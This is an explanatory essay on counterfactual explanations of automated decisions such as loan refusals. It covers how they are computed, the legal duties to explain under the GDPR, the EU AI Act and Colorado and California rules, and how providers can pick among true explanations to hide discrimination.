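# The Fairness and Societal Risks of Counterfactual Explanations

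## What a counterfactual explanation is and what it is meant to protect

When a bank's model refuses a loan, the bank can tell the applicant, "With €3,000 more income, you would have got the loan." This is a counterfactual explanation, which states changes to a person's data that would have led the model to a different decision. Such explanations can also be given to a job applicant rejected by a screening program or a seller banned from an online marketplace for suspected fraud. The provider is the organisation that makes the decision and explains it to the recipient, the person the decision is about.

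*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought the idea into the debate on automated decisions. In its version of the loan letter, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation roughly as a statement that the model returned this score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other values while everything else stayed the same.

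A counterfactual explanation describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a man who trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. He would not trust her if she had another star sign, but that has no bearing on whether Capricorns are trustworthy. In the same way, an explanation that a higher income would have led to a loan can be accurate about the model even if income has little to do with who repays.

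### How the search works

Usually many different changes would turn a refusal into an acceptance, so the provider needs a rule for picking one. Wachter and colleagues borrowed theirs from the philosophy of counterfactuals, which appeals to the "closest possible world", the one that differs least from the actual world. They turned closeness into a quantity that a computer can minimise. For a person with data x, the search looks for the hypothetical data x′ that make this expression as small as possible:

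λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the list of values the provider holds about the applicant (income, savings and so on), and x′ is an altered copy of that list. The function f is the trained model, which turns a list into a score, and y′ is the score the applicant would have needed. The squared term is zero when the altered list gets exactly that score, and it grows as the score moves away from y′. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the altered list differs from the real one, and λ sets how much the squared term counts relative to this distance. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to y′. If y′ is the pass mark, the result lies on the decision boundary, which separates the inputs the model accepts from those it rejects.

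The search adjusts the input data to reach a desired score while the model stays fixed. The same optimisation software can also train a model, by adjusting its internal weights to fit the data. Because the search can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, Wachter and colleagues run it several times from random starting points and keep the best result.

Everything now depends on d. Their suggestion was:

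d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each feature k, the sum adds the size of the change divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people in the data differ from one another. The MAD is the median of people's distances from the feature's median. Suppose a bank's data hold five people with incomes of €20,000, €26,000, €32,000, €38,000 and €50,000. The median income is €32,000, and the distances from it are €12,000, €6,000, €0, €6,000 and €18,000, so the MAD is €6,000. Dividing by the MAD puts euros of income and years of employment on a common scale, and one very rich customer barely affects the MAD.

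Suppose the model would have accepted an applicant with either €3,000 more income or €2,000 more savings, and the MAD is €6,000 for income and €2,000 for savings. The scaled distance is 3,000 / 6,000 = 0.5 for the income change and 2,000 / 2,000 = 1.0 for the savings change, so the search returns the income change. Now suppose her finances, the model and the two routes to the loan stay the same, but the incomes in the data lie closer together, at €28,000, €30,000, €32,000, €34,000 and €50,000. The income MAD drops to €2,000 and the distance for the income change rises to 1.5, so the search returns the savings change and she receives a letter advising her to save more.

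Whether the changes are squared before they are added also affects the answer. Suppose partial changes count in proportion, so that four fifths of the income rise plus one fifth of the savings rise would also win the loan. With the first set of MADs, the total for this combination (€2,400 more income and €400 more savings) is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, more than the 0.5 for income alone. With squared changes, the total is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, less than the 0.25 for income alone, so the applicant's letter would list two required changes. Wachter and colleagues chose the sum without squares partly because it tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to read.

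In their own experiment, the choice of distance measure substantially changed the answer for one student. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would bring individual students up to an average prediction. The student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unscaled squared distances, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, far outside the range of real grades, and an exam score of 20.6. Scaling by the standard deviation gave 2.9 and 34.1. With the MAD distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

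### Distance is not effort

A reader of the loan letter will probably take "€3,000 more income" to be the easiest way to get a loan, but nothing in the formula supports that. The MAD measures how widely a feature varies among the people in the provider's data, and the formula doesn't account for the effort a change would take this applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two hypothetical competing lenders. An additional year in the job counts the same as $5,000 of annual income in one lender's data and $10,000 in the other's. The lenders could send the same applicant different explanations, and no fact about her life would determine which is right. A change that is easy for one person may also be impossible for another.

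DiCE is a widely used program for generating counterfactual explanations. Its documentation page *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* treats the inverse of a feature's MAD as a measure of how hard the feature is to change. By this measure, weekly working hours are about three times harder to change than age in a standard dataset of American incomes. The page acknowledges that this may sound odd, since nobody can change their age, and explains that ages vary more in the data than working hours do. Users can set their own weights, but DiCE uses the inverse MAD by default.

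Wachter and colleagues offered their distance measure as a sensible first choice that others should refine for each task, and they warned that the smallest change may not be the most helpful one to report. Later work has often used distance to measure effort anyway. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) observes that definitions of dissimilarity between people and definitions of effort may be used interchangeably. *RecourseBench* (2026), a recent test suite, uses straight-line distance as the overall cost of the recommended changes. Yet *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody had seriously benchmarked the functions meant to quantify effort. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) reports that the assumption that people accept and act on the smallest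 change also had no empirical support.

Some comparisons have no technical answer. In *“What if…?”-explanations*, the legal scholar Katja de Vries asks whether a banned seller is more similar to an otherwise identical seller of another gender or to one with an extra year of high school. Somebody has to decide, and she objects less to the decision than to its being presented as neutral mathematics.

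### Three aims, and why providers liked the method

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people act, and set three aims from the recipient's point of view. An explanation should help her understand why the model reached its decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a better one in future. Their loan letter could serve all three aims. The applicant learns that income mattered. If the bank has recorded her income as £30,000 but she earns £46,000, she knows which record to dispute. If the record is correct, she knows roughly what pay rise would make it worth applying again.

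The second and third aims are now called contestation and recourse. Contestation means demanding that the provider review, correct or revoke a decision it has already made. Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a better decision in future by changing something about her situation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, stress that contestation concerns a past decision and recourse a future one, and that they solve different problems. An applicant seeking recourse accepts the refusal and tries to get a better decision next time, while one who contests it argues that the provider got it wrong. Huang and Grote also report an argument by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano that recourse matters morally because people can plan their lives only if the institutions around them behave in a regular and understandable way and allow unfavourable results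 to be put right.

Counterfactual explanations have three practical advantages. Standard optimisation techniques can generate them efficiently, even for large neural networks. They are also easy to read, because the recipient gets one sentence about her own circumstances. Rival methods fit a simple model that imitates the complex one in the neighbourhood of her case, and Wachter and colleagues showed that such a model can point in opposite directions depending on how large a neighbourhood it covers. Finally, the provider does not have to disclose the model, which protects trade secrets and makes the system harder to game. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues argued that providers could explain their decisions whatever the disputed right to an explanation in European data protection law turned out to require.

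In *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, Sokol and Flach (2019) described such statements as becoming a de facto standard, and Huang and Grote now treat them as the standard approach. Barocas and colleagues list five reasons for this popularity. Four are conveniences for the provider, which can use as complex a model as it likes, keep that model secret, automate its explanations and appear to comply with the law. Only the fifth, the promise of a concrete justification or precise instructions, directly helps the recipient.

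### Four measures of quality

Researchers compare methods on four main properties, for which Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, give standard definitions.

- **Validity**: the change flips the decision. For a whole method, this is the share of its explanations that do so.
- **Proximity**: the change is small under some chosen distance, such as the MAD distance above.
- **Sparsity**: the change touches few features.
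- **Plausibility**: the altered data describe a realistic person.

Validity guarantees less than it may seem to. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that no method can always return an answer, build it only from new values, and also guarantee that everybody with those values gets a different decision. Nearly all existing methods offer a weaker guarantee, that the change works for this one person if her other data stay the same.

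Plausibility became a separate requirement because a search for the nearest accepted input can end at something that could not exist, like the grade average of 8.4. To measure plausibility, Furman and colleagues estimate how probable the altered data are, RecourseBench measures their distance to the nearest real cases, and *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) checks how well a neural network trained on the dataset can reconstruct the altered data. Even a plausible counterfactual may describe someone the recipient cannot become. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant with a high school diploma who is advised to get a master's degree.

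There are also trade-offs between the measures. When Furman and colleagues ran 14 methods on 18 datasets, no method was best on every measure. For instance, the method with the closest explanations tended to produce less realistic ones.

Good scores on computed measures also do not reliably predict what people think of an explanation. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such measures with the ratings 167 people gave to 85 explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all the explanations, sparsity and proximity had almost no correlation with the combined rating (below 0.1 in size). The only measure with a significant correlation, about 0.31, was how much closer the altered case lay to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class. Raters preferred fewer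 and smaller changes for mushrooms but leaned towards fuller explanations for obesity. The study used a single method and at most 30 explanations per dataset, so it could have missed weaker correlations, but it should have found any measure that closely matched human judgement.

Even a measure that matched people's ratings would leave out the protective effect, which is whether an explanation actually helps its recipient get a better outcome, challenge the decision successfully or discover discrimination. A provider can compute all four properties without ever hearing from the recipient again. The counterfactual in the letter, €3,000 more income, flips the decision, lies 0.5 away, changes one feature and describes an ordinary customer. It would score just as well if no better-paid job were open to her, if the bank had recorded her savings wrongly, which the letter gives her no reason to check,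 or if the model would have accepted her on her current income had she been a man.

### Protected attributes and proxies

Sex and ethnicity are protected attributes, characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination. Sometimes a counterfactual explanation directly shows the role of such an attribute in a decision. Sokol and Flach trained a model on German credit data and found that a woman's loan decision would have changed had she been a man. In the law school experiment, explanations generated with the MAD distance changed the Black students' race to white as well as raising their exam scores.

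If changing a person's race is part of what flips the decision in a counterfactual explanation, then under the distances used here the model's treatment of her depends on race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged does not rule out this dependence because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, each explanation covers only some of what a decision depends on. Barocas and colleagues warn that searching for whatever is easiest to change may lead the recipient to believe that the outcome was within her control when it depended largely on her race.

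A model can still discriminate after the protected attribute is removed from its data, because other features can be proxies for it. A proxy is an apparently neutral feature that carries information about a protected attribute, as a postcode does where ethnic groups live in different districts. A model without ethnicity data can still refuse people because of their postcode, and its explanations will mention addresses and incomes but not ethnicity. Wachter and colleagues themselves trust statistics on large numbers of decisions more than explanations of single decisions for finding systematic bias.

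## Establishing what the law requires an explanation to do

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation, which had been disputed. The Court suggested that one way to satisfy this right is to provide a statement very like a counterfactual explanation.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that an organisation makes about a person by automated means alone, if they have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way. Where a contract or her consent makes such a decision lawful, she can put her point of view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) lets her demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers could argue over what those words require because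 the regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71, in its preamble.

### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the Court calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to give her any more information than she already had.

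CK had a score and a statement that Dun & Bradstreet had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score, and that the company had broken the GDPR. The ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing more. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused because it thought the company had already done enough.

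CK challenged that refusal before Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert wanted the company to disclose the personal data behind each factor in the score (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

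There was good reason to check, because the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. A counterfactual explanation computed from the equal-weighting calculation would not have helped her, since that calculation gave her a good score and so produced no refusal to reverse.

It was also unclear who had made the decision, since the operator had refused the contract and Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied the score. The Court of Justice paused CK's case until December 2023, when it ruled in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), another credit scoring case. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, that judgment established that a credit scoring company itself makes an automated individual decision when it carries out a credit check.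 Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the operator could say that it did not know how the score was produced and the scoring company could say that it had refused nobody. The Vienna court still wanted an answer in CK's case, because *SCHUFA* had not settled what an explanation must contain.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

In paragraph 57 of its judgment, the Court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. Under paragraph 58, the provider must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The Court derived this from the purpose of the right, arguing in paragraphs 55 and 56 that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot make full use of their right to contest it.

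Under paragraph 59, a provider cannot comply just by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the Vienna expert's list would therefore not have been an adequate explanation by itself. Under paragraph 61, the recipient must be able to understand which of her personal data the provider used, and the provider cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain it. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the provider used those data.

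If the profiling that led to the refusal differed from the calculation Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the word "actually" in paragraph 58 meant that the company had to explain the difference and how it had reached the real result (paragraph 65). She could also demand the profile that the company had supplied to the operator (paragraph 64).

### Whether a counterfactual explanation is enough

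In paragraph 62, on profiling of the kind CK experienced, the Court wrote that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it transparent and intelligible enough to tell a person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the definition of a counterfactual explanation. The CDBF commentary makes the same connection, citing Wachter and colleagues, and calls the approach a good method.

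The paragraph allows this form of explanation but does not require it. "Could" leaves the judgment to the national court, and "inter alia" allows other forms. The press release uses equally cautious wording, stating that such information "could in particular be appropriate". A provider can therefore comply without issuing counterfactual explanations, and a provider that issues them has no guarantee that a court will accept them.

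Paragraph 61 shows how a true counterfactual explanation might fall short. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who earns at least €33,000, and an applicant earns €30,000. The bank can truthfully write, "With €3,000 more income, you would have got the loan." Now suppose the bank requires €33,000 in her district but only €28,000 in the next one. The letter is still true, but the bank has also used her address, and she would have got the loan on her current income if she lived a few streets away. She cannot learn this from the letter, although she is supposed to be able to understand which of her data the bank used. Sparsity, which researchers treat as a mark of quality, makes the problem worse, because an explanation that mentions fewer features reveals less of the data behind the decision.

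The bank could correct the letter by listing the data it used. Even then, the applicant would know that the bank had used her address but not that her address had caused the refusal. A strict court might read the phrase "the extent to which a variation" as requiring several counterfactuals, covering each important piece of data, while a lenient one might accept a single sentence about income. The Court of Justice set no minimum number of counterfactuals and gave no rule for choosing among the many changes that would have reversed a decision.

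### Trade secrets and false explanations

As a rule, Austrian law excluded access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court held in paragraph 75 that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A provider that claims secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the recipient may see (paragraph 74). The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, including the list of scores that the expert had requested.

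The Vienna court had also asked whether an explanation must be detailed enough for the recipient to check whether it is true. The Court of Justice answered a narrower question, pointing out in paragraph 63 that a different part of Article 15 lets her check that the provider's data about her are correct. It did not require that she be able to check the explanation itself.

If an authority or court obtains the protected information, an expert could use the formula and CK's data to recalculate her score and compare it with the one she received. A counterfactual explanation is even simpler to test, because the expert only has to enter the altered data and see whether the decision changes. The applicant cannot do this without access to the model.

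Getting a case that far takes persistence. The Court of Justice answered more than five years after CK won her first ruling. Because the Court interprets EU law but does not decide the underlying dispute, the case then returned to Vienna for the national court to apply the judgment.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The duty in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies only to decisions made entirely by automated means. A second European right, in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, also covers decisions in which a person had the final say. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the act, with one category excepted. High-risk systems include those used for employment, education, credit and insurance. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental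 rights.

The organisation must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. (The act calls this organisation the deployer and the system's developer the provider.) A counterfactual explanation can do only part of this. "With €3,000 more income, you would have got the loan" identifies one element of the decision but does not show whether the system decided alone, made a recommendation or produced one score among several. CDBF expects that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could help determine the scope of Article 86. If courts follow that judgment, they might accept a counterfactual as an account of the main elements and ask for a separate description of the system's role.

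It is unclear whether anybody can use this right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* records an earlier timetable, under which the right would apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. According to the law firm Cooley, this law postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

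The amended *Article 113* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the scope of the delay in the same way. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on this wording it kept the general starting date and has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include Article 6(2), which classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that its credit model is not legally a high-risk system until December 2027, and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists. The bank's reading seems to fit the purpose of the delay better, while the applicant's keeps closer to the dates that the legislators changed. For now, someone refused by an automated system has a stronger case under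 the GDPR.

### Colorado and the principal reasons for a refusal

In the United States, new rules in Colorado and California are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced a broader AI act from 2024 that never took effect. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

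The law covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential public services, even if a human makes the final decision. It applies to refusals and to terms bad enough to limit someone's access, which could include an unusually high deposit on a flat. Fraud prevention is exempt, so an online seller whom a marketplace bans on suspicion of fraud would probably receive no explanation under this law, even if she lost her livelihood as a result.

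After an adverse decision, the provider has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain the recipient's rights and tell her how to find out which system it used and where the data came from. The legislature left the details to the state's attorney general. In August, the Colorado Department of Law published a draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), that would also require providers to specifically and accurately describe the principal reasons for the outcome. Under this draft, "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but a reference to the provider's internal standards would not. The department revised the draft in October, and the Colorado Attorney General's Office accepted comments until 26 October. The law requires final rules by 1 January.

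A principal reason can differ from the change in a counterfactual explanation. Suppose a scoring system has a pass mark of 100 and an applicant scores 96. A past bankruptcy lowered her score by 40 points, and a short time in her current job lowered it by 5. One more year in the job would restore those 5 points and take her to 101. A search for the smallest sufficient change may well select that one, so her letter would read, "With one more year in your job, you would have got the loan." This is true, but the bankruptcy lowered her score eight times as much. A notice that mentioned only her job would arguably misstate the principal reason. A notice that gave both reasons would fit the draft much better, but she would not learn from it that she had missed the loan by 4 points. The August draft did not define "principal", so providers would still have some freedom in ranking reasons.

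The two kinds of explanation coincide when a single cut-off decides the case. In one of the draft's sample notices, an applicant for a housing grant learns that her income exceeds the programme's limit of $75,000, and that this led to an automatic denial. She can work out the counterfactual by subtracting the limit from her income. Providers may also add information the rules do not require, so a lender could include a counterfactual explanation with its list of reasons.

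The draft requires more detail when a reason is itself a model's output. If a landlord charged a tenant double the usual deposit because a system put her risk of damaging property at 82 out of 100, the notice would have to give that score and identify the data behind it, such as her rental history and credit score. A counterfactual explanation that said only "with a lower risk score, you would have paid the normal deposit" would not meet this requirement. Under the draft, a provider would also commit a breach simply by being unable to explain its system. A company could not defend an inaccurate list of reasons by arguing that its model was too complex to understand.

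Loan applicants are a special case because the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to send them certain notices. Under the Colorado law, a lender that sends one of these notices need not send a second if the first also meets the state's requirements. The August draft would have let the lender meet them by adding to that notice the information about the system, its data and the applicant's rights. The explanation of why she was unsuccessful would then come from the federal notice.

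Business groups have objected to the revised draft, partly over when the duty applies. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) criticises a presumption that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output and then decided in line with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently.

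The objection has some force, because the law requires that the output affect the outcome. Testing this means asking a counterfactual question, whether the reviewer would have decided differently without the score. The applicant cannot answer that question, but the provider has access to the reviewer and the records. The revised draft lets providers rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Without the presumption, a provider could avoid explaining its system by claiming that its staff had happened to agree with it.

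### Who can act on a false notice in Colorado

A recipient in Colorado can ask the provider to correct inaccurate data and to have a trained person reconsider the decision. The law exempts scores and predictions from correction, and the provider must offer human review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. But the provider appoints the reviewer, so no independent person examines the explanation at this stage.

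She cannot sue under the new law if she believes the notice is false, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give an offender 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. According to Crenshaw, the department has announced that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would take up two fifths of one full-time employee's time. With so little staff time, the department is unlikely to test many notices against the models they describe.

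For at least three years, providers must keep the records needed to show that they complied. These may include version numbers and logs of changes to the system, but the law does not expressly require a provider to preserve a working copy of the model. An investigator who wanted to test an old counterfactual explanation would need the version of the model that made the decision.

### California's access right

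California's rules come from regulations under the state's existing privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan compares them with Colorado's in *A view from DC* (2026). California's rules cover fewer providers than Colorado's because the privacy law applies only to businesses that have annual revenue of roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

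For California's rules to apply, the system must also "substantially replace" human decision-making. If a loan officer understands the model's score, considers it together with other relevant information and has the authority to decide otherwise, the rules do not apply. The same bank could still owe its Colorado customers an explanation, because in Colorado the score only has to influence the decision. California's rules are also limited to decisions to provide or deny something, while Colorado's include decisions to offer it on sufficiently unfavourable terms.

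Californians who are covered can ask for more detail about the model. As Zweifel-Keegan describes the access right, a business must explain how the system processed the person's information, including the parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output to reach the decision. A counterfactual explanation contains none of this information, so it could only supplement the required answer. It is unclear whether most people would understand the parameters. In the EU, the Court of Justice refused to treat a formula as an explanation because recipients might not understand it.

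A California business must also let people either opt out of the automated process beforehand or appeal afterwards to a human who can overturn the decision. One exception covers systems that an employer or school uses solely to assess how well applicants would perform, as long as the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

### The four duties compared

| Duty | Who is covered | What the provider must explain | Would a counterfactual explanation satisfy it? | Who can check that it is true? |
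|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to significant decisions made by automated means alone, including credit scoring | The procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person understands which of her data the provider used | Possibly. A national court may accept one, but it can leave out data that mattered | A supervisory authority or court. The recipient can check her own data |
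| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People significantly affected by decisions based on most Annex III high-risk systems; starting date open to dispute | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | In part. It does not describe the system's role | The article sets up no procedure for checking |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | People who suffer an adverse outcome that a system materially influenced, in seven areas of life | The decision and the system's role; under the draft rules, also the principal reasons | Only as part of a fuller notice, and only if it names the principal reasons | The attorney general. A reviewer chosen by the provider may reconsider the decision |
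| California, from January 2027 | Consumers of larger or data-intensive businesses, where a system substantially replaces human decision-making | On request, how the system processed the person's data, its parameters, its output and how the business used it | No, though a business could add one | On appeal, a human reviewer, if the business offers appeals instead of an opt-out |

A provider could meet any of these duties without revealing that its model discriminates. A woman who is refused may notice the discrimination from a list of the data behind the decision if the model uses sex directly, but probably not if it uses a proxy for sex.

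Colorado covers discrimination in separate laws, under which both the provider and the developer can be liable in proportion to their fault. Complying with the disclosure rules is no defence to a discrimination claim. To bring such a claim, however, a recipient would usually need to know how the system had treated other people. The August draft allowed but did not require providers to include statistics on the system's most common outputs and how many people had received each.

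## Choosing which explanation to disclose

Several counterfactual explanations are usually true, because a refused applicant could cross the decision boundary at many points. None of these laws specifies which to send, so a provider that sends only one chooses which one. Wachter and colleagues thought that a varied set of explanations would often help the applicant more than the closest one alone.

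Much of the variety in explanations comes from the software. Checking every possible change would take far too long, so most programs take shortcuts and stop at a good enough answer. A different program, setting or even random starting point can therefore lead to a different explanation. Developers can also often train several different models that do the same task equally well, a complication that *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) tries to address. Researchers call the resulting differences between explanations the disagreement problem.

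### How far the methods disagree

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, compared ten counterfactual explanation methods and two methods of other kinds on 40 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each method explained 200 decisions by each model, for a total of 192,000 explanations.

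One case comes from Adult, a dataset of American incomes. The model predicted that a 26-year-old Native American widow earned less than $50,000. Nine of the ten methods found a counterfactual. Two changed her sex, four changed her race, and the other three changed neither. Of those three, DiCE made her 50 years old and gave her a large capital gain, while the other two changed only her capital gain, to $8,614. A lender with a model like this could avoid mentioning sex or race by using one of those three methods.

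However, a change of race in an explanation does not prove that race mattered. Two of the four methods that changed the woman's race also added the $8,614, which was enough by itself to change the result. Some methods find a similar real person who got the other result and copy that person's data, including details that made no difference.

Brughmans and colleagues measured how easily a provider could keep a feature out of an explanation by calculating the share of features that at least one method left unchanged for a given person. The average was 99.6% across the counterfactual methods, and 100% on the Adult and German credit datasets. A provider that wanted to avoid mentioning sex could nearly always find an explanation that left it out.

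The figure is less dramatic than it looks, partly because sparse explanations omit most features anyway. The sparsest method changed only about 15% of features, so it left out about 85% without anyone choosing to. The average also includes features that the models may hardly have used, and it treats each feature separately. A provider that needed to omit sex, marital status and every other telltale feature at once would have fewer explanations to choose from.

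Getting a particular feature into an explanation was harder. Together, the ten methods mentioned about 62% of the features for a typical person with the random forest and 63% with the neural network. But sometimes the choice is very wide. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) shows the explanations for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One method changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, DiCE changed only the applicant's other investments, and another method changed all 14 features, including sex.

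### What a provider can gain

Most people who choose an explanation method probably have no hidden motive. Brughmans and colleagues cite interviews by Krishna and colleagues in which 84% of practitioners said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. With no accepted way to resolve the conflicts, practitioners tended to use the method they knew best. Having several explanations even helps a company's own data scientists when they are looking for faults in a model. Problems arise when the provider and the recipient want different things, as a bank and a refused applicant often do.

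A bank can reduce its legal risk by choosing explanations that don't reveal discrimination. In an example from Goethals and colleagues, a bank favours one demographic group without justification. It could truthfully tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group. Instead it tells her, also truthfully, that she would have got it with twice her income. She loses her grounds for a challenge, and the bank's model looks fairer than it is, which researchers call fairwashing.

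DiCE makes this easy, because the user can list the features that an explanation may change. If the bank leaves sex off the list, none of its explanations will mention sex, even if the model relies on it. The setting also has a legitimate use, since there is little point in advising applicants to change their sex. A bank that wanted to hide discrimination could therefore say it was only trying to give practical advice, and an outsider would find it hard to show otherwise.

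Providers can also use explanations to steer people. Suppose an employer's model treats older and younger applicants alike, but the employer would rather not hire older ones. It could send younger applicants advice they can easily follow and older applicants advice they can't. Anyone who examined only the model would find nothing wrong. A lender could instead choose explanations for profit. Goethals and colleagues, citing Barocas and colleagues, note that loan decisions also involve an interest rate, so a lender could recommend the changes that would bring the applicant to the rate most profitable for the lender. These scenarios are hypothetical, and nobody seems to know how common such behaviour is.

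*Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* describes how providers could sell advertising next to their explanations. A rejected job applicant might read that she would have got an interview if she had known the programming language Python, and see an advertisement for a Python course beside the explanation. Advertisers would bid for the space in an automatic auction lasting no more than a tenth of a second, and the employer would get a share of the money.

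According to the paper, advertising would have the benefit of giving companies a reason to explain their decisions to consumers, which few do at present. But it would also give them a reason to choose explanations that are worse for the consumer. In the paper's example, an applicant called Sally could have got an interview by learning Python, gaining three more years' experience or getting an MBA from a top business school. Python would probably be easiest for her, but if business schools pay more per click, the employer earns more by telling her to get the MBA. The employer could also give her what the paper calls a "spam explanation", which includes unnecessary features because they attract higher bids.

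The paper estimates that explanations for all credit card applications in the United States would bring in only about $1.6 million a year from advertising. Most of this would come from 15.1 million refusals, with 2.56% of recipients clicking on an advertisement at $3.44 a click, or about nine cents per refusal. An acceptance would bring in less than half a cent. No sensible lender would turn away a good customer for nine cents, although the paper warns that providers might reject more people to increase advertising revenue. But choosing between two true explanations for somebody it has already refused costs the lender nothing, so even a few cents could affect which one it discloses.

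### Explanation hacking

*Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares the provider's position to p-hacking, a well-known problem in the social sciences. A researcher who tries enough analyses of the same data will eventually get a statistically significant result by luck, and can publish only that one. A provider can likewise generate thousands of counterfactuals for one decision and pick one it likes. It could even give its customers and its regulator conflicting explanations.

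Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think the emphasis on recourse increases the danger. They imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old woman. Two counterfactual explanations are true: she would have got the loan if she had been five to ten years younger, or if she had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. Her age counted most in the decision, and the change in age is also the closest to the decision boundary. But she can't become younger, so a bank that wants to give useful advice will tell her about her debt and income, and she won't find out that her age was the main reason for the refusal.

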